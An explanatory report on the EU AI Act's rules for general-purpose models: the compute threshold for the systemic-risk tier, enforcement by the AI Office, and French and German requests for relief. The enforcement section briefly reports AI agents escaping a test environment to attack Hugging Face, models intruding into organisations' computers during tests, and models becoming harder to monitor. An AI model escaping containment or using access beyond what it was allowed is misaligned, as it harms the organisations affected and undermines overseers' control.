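# EU rules for smaller frontier models, open-source models and computing power

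## What does the EU require of AI models today?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Its scope ranges from software that screens job applicants to chatbots and deepfakes. One part deals with the large AI models that many such products run on. That part has a basic tier of rules for all general-purpose models and a stricter tier for the most capable ones, identified mainly by how much computing power was used to train them. France, Germany and other member states have asked Brussels to change where the stricter tier begins, mainly to spare European developers. The strength of their case depends first on what each tier requires of developers.

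### Models and computing power

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained core that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is that core plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses models such as GPT-5. The two sets of rules can overlap, as they do for AI agents, which are programs that act on their own by calling other software. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its questions and answers on the Act that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system.

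The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release. It has no numerical threshold, but the Commission gave one in its guidelines for providers. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the guidelines cover models that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language. This threshold only indicates how the Commission interprets the definition, and the Act's wording takes precedence.

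A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single sum or multiplication of the kind that computers carry out by the trillion while they train a model. Training compute is the total number of them. To get a feel for the sizes, take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one modern AI chip can do at full speed. It would need about three years for 10^23 FLOP and about 317 years for 10^25. Ten thousand such chips would get through the first in under three hours and the second in twelve days. (Real training runs take longer, because chips seldom work at full speed, and which operations belong in the total is a dispute of its own.)

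"Frontier model" usually means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the group changes with every major release. "Smaller frontier model" can mean a model near the frontier that took less compute to train than the leading models, or a model from a company much smaller than OpenAI or Google, however much compute it took. A model can be smaller in one sense but not the other, since Google can train a compact model and a start-up can rent enough chips to train a very large one. The Act's tiers depend on the model, so a firm of 200 people whose model is in the stricter tier has in substance the same duties as OpenAI, apart from some procedural relief based on company size.

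### The two tiers

The basic tier covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its seat. Article 53 gives it four duties:

- draw up technical documentation of the model and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need about its capabilities and limits;
- put in place a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
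- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models escape the first two of these, unless the model belongs to the stricter tier.

That stricter tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of such models and significantly affects the EU market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms more concretely: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

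A model can enter this tier in two ways. First, the Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model. The provider must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. Second, the Commission can designate a model that used less compute, based on criteria in an annex to the Act that include the model's autonomy and its ability to use tools. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons and no sooner than six months after the decision.

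Article 55 adds those duties on top of the basic four:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, which means organised attempts to find its weak points and ways to misuse it;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack and theft.

The basic duties are largely paperwork, which a developer completes once for each model and then keeps up to date. The Article 55 duties require people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, computers to run those tests, and attention for as long as the model stays on the market. Most of what a small developer would save by staying below the threshold comes from avoiding the Article 55 duties.

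### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not settle how thorough an evaluation has to be, or what level of risk is too high for a model to be released. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and other groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, and the safety and security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

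Signing the Code is voluntary, and the legal duties are the same for companies that don't sign. Following the Code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they meet the law, which other companies must show by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI have signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are putting it into practice.

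Mistral, the best-known European developer, has signed the Code alongside its American competitors. This is relevant to the argument about European developers, but it does not show how much compliance costs.

### The dates, and what the omnibus left alone

The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the first year, its staff held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers instead. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, which leaves about eight months as of December 2026. For newer models, the duties apply from the first day on the market.

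In July 2026 the EU amended the Act in substance for the first time. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, and most news reports about a "delay" of the AI Act refer to it. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which are AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The model rules, including the stricter tier, stayed on schedule, as both National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* point out.

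The omnibus also expanded the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that already had sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Office now also supervises AI systems built on the provider's own model, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. For a company like OpenAI, this means the Office oversees both the model and the chatbot under the Act.

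### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has considerable formal powers. It can demand documents, get access to a model for its own evaluations and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with turnover below €500 million, the higher figure is €15 million, so the maximum fine can be a larger share of turnover for a small developer than for a large one.

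*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates models and fines providers. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to the weights (the trained parameters), and it can have the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Before fining a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

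The Commission has not visibly used any of its heavier powers. It describes the compliance dialogues as its first tool of choice, and its first formal step was to send requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely right, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

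Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that on 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests, without naming them. Mondaq's more detailed account describes two sets of requests. According to Mondaq, the figure of more than 30 refers to the set on copyright and training data, which went to companies that had published no training summary and had taken no part in the informal dialogues. The other set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. If Mondaq is right, much of the first enforcement round was about the basic tier.

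Incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models prompted the safety questions. In July, agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had intruded into the computers of three organisations during tests. By November all the companies had answered the August requests, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was not satisfied with what she knew about the incidents. The AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU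 AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the two companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She thinks the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. That is awkward because this tier relies heavily on what providers report about themselves.

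It is unclear whether these incidents amount to a breach. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was "investigating" both companies, and added that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. "Investigating" is probably too strong, since a month later Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible later step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). One likely point of legal dispute is the exception for models in research and development before release, because the agents escaped during tests. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The exception also seems to offer little help where the model being tested was already on sale.

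The AI Office is also small for the job. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff, depending on the 2027 EU budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which has pressed for early enforcement, argued that with so few people, the office should concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models.

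The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, with allowance for trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it appears that the Commission has neither published this list nor announced a decision designating a particular model under the AI Act. (It did designate ChatGPT in August 2026, but as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act.) Designations do not look imminent. In February, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had put off its work on the criteria for designating models. Without the list, outsiders have to estimate which models are in the stricter tier, and they cannot check against an official count how many European models the 10^25 threshold catches.

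## Why can a national government not simply change these rules at home?

A French or German minister who thinks the 10^25 threshold is too low cannot get the national parliament to raise it. An EU directive sets goals and leaves each country to write its own law to reach them, while a regulation applies everywhere as it stands. The AI Act is a regulation, and so is the omnibus that amended it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ends with the standard statement that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". France therefore has no national version of Article 55 that its parliament could soften. If the French parliament passed a law that contradicted the Act, French courts would have to set that law aside, and the Commission could take France to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines.

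The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to replace differing national rules with common ones so that products and services can move freely in the single market. The European Commission concluded in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that became the omnibus, that only the EU can amend the Act, because the EU adopted it, and that it has to do so by another regulation.

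Governments that want stricter rules have little more room than those that want looser ones. The Act's first recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles) rules out national restrictions on AI systems unless the Act expressly allows them. The recital does not mention AI models, so a lawyer could argue that countries may still add duties for them. But extra national duties on safety testing would overlap with Article 55, and a developer could challenge them as an obstacle to the single market. Article 114 allows new, stricter national rules only if the country has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, the problem is specific to its territory, and the Commission approves. A chatbot model sold in 27 countries would be unlikely to meet these conditions.

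A government also cannot help its developers by enforcing the rules for models gently. Article 88 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88* reproduces, gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce them. EU data protection law leaves some room for leniency, because national authorities do most of the enforcement. Under the AI Act, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over models when their own tasks require it, but they cannot stop the Commission from using them.

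### What 27 thresholds would do

If the law allowed national thresholds, France might choose 10^26 FLOP while the Netherlands stayed at 10^25. A French developer with a model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP would then be in the basic tier at home, but in the stricter tier as soon as it offered the model to Dutch customers. It would have to do the full Article 55 work or keep the model out of the Netherlands. The developer of an open-weight model could hardly keep it out, since anyone can download the file in one country and upload it again in another. The French exemption would therefore help only a developer that was content with the French market.

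Countries could instead agree to accept any model that another member state had cleared. Developers would then have a reason to seek clearance in the most lenient country, and the other governments would lose control over the models their citizens use.

Following 27 sets of rules also costs a firm of 200 people roughly as much as it costs Google, which can spread the cost over far more revenue. The European Commission acknowledged in its omnibus proposal that compliance already places a disproportionate burden on small and medium-sized firms and on small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown that category. It was referring to the Act as a whole, and most of the companies concerned make systems rather than frontier models. But the same reasoning applies to small model developers, which would be among the first to suffer if each country set its own rules.

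### The routes through Brussels

A government that wants a change has six routes, and only two of them lead to binding law.

| Route | Who decides | What it can change | Rough time | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board | Representatives of the member states | Nothing directly; it advises | Weeks to months | None |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | The 10^25 threshold and some technical details | Drafting, then usually 3 to 6 months | Binding |
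| Guidelines | Commission | The Commission's reading of the Act | A few months | Not binding on courts |
| Code of Practice | Experts draft, Commission assesses, companies sign | How signatories meet their duties | Up to a year | Voluntary |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Anything in the Act | 8 months to over 3 years | Binding |
| Review under Article 112 | Commission | Nothing directly; it can lead to a proposal | Full report due by August 2029 | None |

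The AI Board is the natural place to start. Each member state has one representative on it, and it can adopt opinions and recommendations on how to apply the Act. The Commission must involve the Board when it writes guidelines and take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses a code of practice, but it may still disagree. A minister can use the Board to find out how many other governments want the same change, which affects the chances of success by every other route.

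#### The delegated act

A delegated act is the only way to move the threshold without reopening the law. Article 51(3) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could make a change necessary. The procedure, mostly in Article 97, works as follows:

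1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, receive the same documents at the same time. The public normally has four weeks to comment.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either of them can extend this by another three. An objection from one of them is enough to stop the act.
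4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen before the three months are up if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot amend it. To reject it, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority, broadly a majority of countries that also represents at least 65% of the EU's population. This favours a government that has the Commission's support, because opponents of the change must assemble a majority to block it, whereas in ordinary legislation its supporters must assemble one to pass it. A government without the Commission's support cannot get a change this way, because the Council cannot adopt a delegated act itself.

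The Commission can use delegated acts only for non-essential elements of a law, so it could not abolish the stricter tier or rewrite the Article 55 duties this way. Its reasons for changing the threshold must also be technological. A higher threshold justified only by the needs of European start-ups could be challenged in court, since Article 51(3) does not list competitiveness as a ground. A government that wants to spare its own developers therefore has to argue, with evidence, that the 10^25 threshold no longer identifies the most capable models.

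In principle, a government can sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, when the EU's General Court found that the Commission had missed a legal deadline to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals. But Article 51(3) sets no deadline and requires the Commission to change the threshold only "when necessary", so a similar case would be much harder to win.

The formal timetable also understates how long the whole process takes. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief the AI Board on its plans for the threshold on 18 September 2025. The Commission wanted to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, and the omnibus did leave Article 51 unchanged. As of December 2026, almost fifteen months after the planned briefing, the threshold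 is still 10^25. Most of the delay has come before the three-month period could start.

The power runs until 1 August 2029, then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either of them can withdraw the power earlier, but this would not change any threshold already in force.

#### Guidelines and the Code

Guidelines are quicker. The first set for model providers took about three months in 2025, from the public consultation in April to publication in July. The Commission reviews them regularly, and Article 96 of the Act also lets member states request an update. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law, and because it is the sole enforcer, providers have good reason to follow them. The Court of Justice has final authority over what the law means and can reject the Commission's interpretation.

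The European Commission's guidelines can matter more than their legal status suggests, because they also cover how to count training compute. The Commission includes the compute a provider used to generate artificial training data, if those data are not publicly accessible, but excludes the compute used to train the model that generated them. If it changed such a rule, a model close to 10^25 could cross the threshold while the number in the Act stayed the same. But the guidelines cannot change that number or remove a duty that the Act imposes.

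The Code of Practice is an even weaker way to change the rules. It took about ten months to write, from September 2024 to July 2025, and the Commission has said it will consider formal updates at least every two years. A revision could lighten the recommended testing or reporting for small companies that sign, but it would not change which companies have Article 55 duties or directly benefit companies that had not signed. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a binding implementing act. The European Union's stated reason was that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that signatories comply.

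#### Amending the Act

Parliament and the Council can change anything in the Act, but only the Commission can propose an amendment. Either institution can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. Once the Commission makes a proposal, Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text, with the Council deciding by qualified majority.

The omnibus shows how quickly EU rules can change in the best case. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 6 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It entered into force a little over eight months after the proposal. All sides had a strong reason to hurry, because the high-risk rules they wanted to postpone were about to start. The original Act took more than three years. The Commission's draft dates from April 2021, and European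 Sources Online records a Council position in December 2022, a parliamentary one in June 2023, an informal agreement that December and publication in July 2024. Amending the model rules would probably take longer than the omnibus but less time than the original Act, depending on how controversial the amendment was.

A government that seeks to amend the Act also cannot control the final text. The omnibus began as a simplification package, but the final version added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission also wanted to remove companies' duty to promote AI skills among their staff, but the final law only softened it. Parliament could likewise add new duties to a proposal to ease the rules for small developers.

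#### The periodic review

Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act on a fixed schedule. The yearly review does not help here because it covers only the banned practices and the list of high-risk uses, as the title of the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* indicates. A wider report, covering how well supervision works among other things, is due by 2 August 2028, and an evaluation of the whole Act is due by 2 August 2029. These reports do not change the law by themselves. If the 2029 report led to a proposal, new rules could hardly apply before 2030, so waiting for the review makes sense only for a government with no urgent complaint.

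### One minister, two demands

A minister might want to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and widen the open-source exemption. Raising the threshold is legally simpler, because Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change that number. If the Commission adopted a delegated act on 1 March 2027, the new threshold could apply from June, or from September if Parliament or the Council took an extra three months.

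The second depends on what "wider" means. The exemption covers models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. The Commission can clarify borderline cases through interpretive guidelines, such as whether a developer still qualifies if it gives the model away but sells technical support, and it can revise those guidelines without a vote. But freeing open-source developers from the copyright policy and the training summary as well, or extending the exemption to systemic-risk models, would contradict Article 53(2), which grants the exemption and sets its limits. Article 97 lists every provision that the Commission may alter or supplement by delegated act. For models, these cover the threshold, the criteria for designating models, and the methods and contents of the technical documentation. Article 53(2) is not on the list, so the minister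 would need new legislation for either change. With a proposal in March 2027, that would take until about November 2027 at the speed of the omnibus and until mid-2030 at the speed of the original Act.

Raising the threshold would also meet part of the second demand without new legislation, because the open-source exemption stops where the stricter tier begins. An open-source model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would leave the stricter tier and gain the exemption, unless the Commission designated it individually. A minister who put both demands into one bill would delay the higher threshold, which could otherwise be finished within months.

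### What governments can still do at home

National governments keep most of the tools that involve money. They can fund developers within the EU's limits on state aid, pay for computing power, and buy AI for ministries and hospitals under the common procurement rules. They can also finance research models of any size, because the Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. A government could therefore pay a university to train a research model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the model duties would begin only if the university or a partner company later put it on the market. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

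Governments can also set up their own safety institutes, as France did with INESIA in early 2025. Such an institute can study models, test them with the developer's cooperation and give the AI Office evidence. But it has no power under the Act to make developers change anything or to exempt them from an Article 55 evaluation.

National authorities remain the main supervisors of AI systems, though not of the models beneath them. If a firm in Lyon builds a recruitment tool on a model from Mistral, the French authorities supervise the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. Even when one company makes both, supervision stays national for several sensitive groups of systems, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure, and systems that banks or police forces provide. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises,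 it can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

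## Which governments have asked for changes, and do their reasons hold?

France and Germany have asked most often, and they began before the model rules existed. In November 2023, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, the two governments and Italy circulated a joint paper on general-purpose AI models, then usually called "foundation models". Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that made these models, but the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short descriptions of what a model can do, where it fails and how its maker tested it. Breaking a code would at first carry no sanctions. The governments argued that the risks come from how people use AI, so the law should regulate uses rather than the underlying technology.

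France and Germany each had a start-up to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who by then advised Mistral and owned shares in it, was one of the best-known critics of Parliament's plan.

The three governments failed to prevent binding rules, but the December 2023 compromise addressed much of their practical concern. The 10^25 FLOP threshold covered very few models then on the market, probably GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, and none from Europe. All member states approved the text in February 2024.

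### The requests since 2025

France's next request was narrower. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported on a French government document of 20 January 2025, in which France asked the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria for the stricter tier before the model duties began on 2 August 2025. France also wanted a "legislative pause" for the rest of the Commission's term. The two requests are compatible, because a delegated act can change the threshold without reopening the law. France also proposed extending the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for dominant technology companies, to the whole AI value chain. It was thus asking for lighter rules where they affected its own developers and heavier ones for their largest foreign competitors.

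By July 2025 Germany was also pressing for a higher threshold, according to Bertuzzi. On 29 August, after a joint cabinet meeting in Toulon, the French and German governments announced that they would send the Commission a joint proposal to simplify EU rules on AI, cybersecurity and data (Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*). The Commission planned to brief the AI Board on the threshold three weeks later.

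Germany then sent its own paper, dated 23 October 2025. It asked for the stricter tier to depend on more than computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. This differs from raising the compute threshold, although both are meant to help local firms. Suppose a small company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computers. A higher compute threshold would leave the model in the basic tier unless the Commission designated it, while criteria based on capabilities might put it in the stricter tier from the start. Germany's approach could therefore add duties for some of the developers that France's would spare.

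Most of the German paper was about other parts of the Act. The German government wanted to delay the high-risk rules by a year and to drop the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some users of high-risk systems must carry out. It also wanted to extend the relief available to firms with fewer than ten employees to all firms with fewer than 250.

The omnibus negotiations had a similar focus. The Danish government, which chaired the Council at the time, asked the other member states four questions for a meeting on 15 December 2025, all about the timetable for high-risk systems (Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025)). In February 2026, 21 member states sent written comments on a revised version of the European Commission's proposal. Seven opened with general remarks, none of which mentioned the threshold, though Germany referred back to its October paper. Denmark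 wanted extending the deadlines to remain the main objective. Finland opposed any addition that could delay the law, and a new threshold would have been one.

It is therefore hard to say which governments would oppose easing the rules for model developers. Governments that preferred the current threshold had no need to defend it, because the Commission had not proposed changing it.

### Where the update stands

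The Commission's internal list of priorities from February 2026 included a review of the compute threshold but put off the criteria for designating models, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). France's main request was therefore still on the agenda, but not the item closest to Germany's. LexisNexis added that it was unclear whether "de-prioritised" items could still follow later that year.

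Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected that within months tens of models would pass the threshold, which dates from 2023.

Nothing public since then points to a decision. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones up to August 2028, none of which is a new threshold. The Commission's summary of the AI Board meeting on 18 November, as Uuk relayed it, covers industrial AI, driverless vehicles, AI literacy and the Board's own rules of procedure, but not the threshold. The Commission also does not appear to have published a draft delegated act for comment. France wanted the update by August 2025. Sixteen months later, in early December 2026, the Commission has neither made it nor given a date for it.

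### Why governments want relief

The most obvious motive is to help domestic developers. Bertuzzi described the French and German push for a higher threshold as an attempt to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi and Comte reported that France's economy ministry wants to promote start-ups such as Mistral, while its culture ministry is close to copyright holders. That split may explain why France was cautious about the training summary, a basic duty, and much more direct about the threshold.

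A higher threshold would help European developers less than this suggests, because it would apply to all developers. If it rose to 10^26 FLOP, a Mistral model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would leave the stricter tier, and so would every American and Chinese model trained with that much compute. Mistral would gain an advantage only over providers of models above the new threshold, who would keep their Article 55 duties.

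The 2023 episode also shows the risk of building rules around particular companies. In February 2024, weeks after the member states approved the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment, and some members of Parliament complained that they had made concessions for an independent European champion. Later that year, well before the model duties applied, Aleph Alpha stopped competing on frontier models. The cost of keeping up with much richer competitors is a simpler explanation than the duties, though the company may have anticipated them.

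Dependence on foreign suppliers is a broader concern. President Macron said in Toulon that Europe is "dependent when it comes to cloud technologies". Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the most important thing was to build European foundation models faster, so that Europe does not depend on Chinese and American ones (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The concern is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to raise the threshold. European developers mainly lack chips, capital and customers, and public computing programmes and the Franco-German frontier AI initiative address those shortages more directly. Relying on foreign models also gives Europe more reason to want their makers to test them, report incidents and answer the AI Office's questions.

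Both governments also say they want legal certainty. France asked for guidelines on the Act's definitions, and Germany wanted "more clarity, less overlap and harmonization", in the words of Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2025). The French AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said in Berlin in November 2025 that the Act came with "too many uncertainties" that slowed innovation. Armangau and Genovese (2025), in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*, reported her remark as support for delaying the high-risk rules, so it has little bearing on the rules for models.

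For models, certainty is a reason to keep a compute threshold. A developer can calculate training compute before it starts, so it knows which duties to budget for, but it learns what the model can do only during and after training. Germany's criteria might sort models more accurately, but developers would find it harder to predict how their models would be classified. Settling the pending update would help more, because a company planning a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model for late 2027 cannot tell which tier the model will be in.

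A new threshold would not close a second gap, the lack of official European technical standards, known as harmonised standards, for general-purpose models. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the law, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models, according to European Parliament Research. The Code of Practice does not create that presumption.

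The last reason, supervisors' time, comes more from observers than from ministers, and it may be the best one for a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit in July. If the stricter tier grew to 40 models, the unit would have less than one person for each. That overstates the problem somewhat, because companies release models in families with much the same safety work behind them, and the Act lets the Office choose which models to evaluate. Its first round of questions shows how it chooses. Virkkunen said that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including Chinese ones, and the copyright questions to about twenty. (On her numbers, the "more than 30" companies reported in September were probably both groups together, and not the copyright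 group alone, as Mondaq had it.)

A higher threshold would still save the Office from processing notifications and safety reports for models it does not intend to examine. But the EU could get part of that benefit by hiring more staff, without releasing any developer from its duties.

### What compliance costs

Nearly all the evidence on the cost of the AI Act is about high-risk systems. The omnibus has already postponed those rules, and moving the compute threshold would not change them. The two sets of costs differ in almost every respect:

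| | Stricter tier for models | High-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A small number of developers of very large models | Makers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices |
| Main work | Tests for dangerous abilities, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | Risk management, data quality, documentation, conformity checks |
| Applies from | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
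| Official estimate | Apparently none | About €9,000 to €14,500 for an average system |

The estimate in the table comes from the Commission's impact assessment of April 2021. It assumed that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000, that meeting the requirements adds €6,000 to €7,000, and that checking conformity adds another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these additions equal 5% to 9% of the system's price. A company without a quality management system would pay far more, because setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, according to a supporting study. None of these figures covers the model duties, which Parliament and the Council added to the Act after the Commission's proposal.

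More recent evidence comes from *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which draws on 15 interviews held in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 stakeholders. The researchers deliberately chose a mix of small and large companies and civil society organisations, from sectors such as banking, healthcare and manufacturing. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks.

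Most of the interviewees supported the Act's aims but complained about putting it into practice. Their most concrete complaints were about duplication. N26, an online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with risk rules that German banks already follow. Tiplu, which makes medical software, feared a second audit on top of the one for medical devices. A small legal technology firm said each product now needs an extra round of legal review. But Empion, a recruitment company, found the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said it would document its systems anyway. SAP, the software company, preferred one European law to 27 national ones.

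The study helps identify where firms struggle, but it cannot show how much they spend. Fifteen hand-picked interviews do not give an average, and companies that expect a law to change have an incentive to stress its burdens. The examples of overlap are convincing because anyone can check them against the laws, but they concern banks and medical devices, and changing the threshold would not remove any of the overlaps. For model providers, Hacker and colleagues propose changes concerning open-source models, companies that modify another firm's model, and review of the Code of Practice.

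The cost of the Article 55 duties has to be estimated. Training a model with exactly 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours, assuming chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second but manage 40% of that in practice. At €2 per chip-hour, the final run would cost about €14 million. If the developer also employed ten testing and security specialists at €150,000 a year each and spent €500,000 a year on outside testers and computing for the tests, the total would be €2 million a year, or about 14% of the cost of the run. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the same spending would be about 1.4% of the cost of the run.

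These staffing figures are assumptions, and a real programme could cost several times more or less. The share of the total budget would be lower, because developers also pay for failed runs, experiments, data and salaries. Even if the numbers are off, the burden should still be greatest for developers just above the threshold, because the work depends more on what a model can do than on how much its training cost. The cost argument is most plausible for a company of 50 or 100 people that trains one such model and has little revenue.

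It is less plausible for Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. Mistral would also do some of this work without the Act. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it and 15 other companies promised to publish plans for assessing severe risks from their models, and large customers such as banks ask for security testing anyway. Only work beyond this counts as a cost of Article 55, and the government requests that have become public contain no estimate of that cost.

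### The case against relief

Opponents of relief also tend to argue about the Act as a whole. Shortly before the Commission presented the omnibus in November 2025, three civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen that the planned changes went "far beyond mere simplification" and would deregulate core parts of data protection law and the AI Act. Members of Parliament told Armangau and Genovese that the main winners would be large American technology companies, which they accused of stalling on the existing rules. They have a point about the threshold, because OpenAI, Google and Meta can all produce models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and a higher threshold would exempt those models too.

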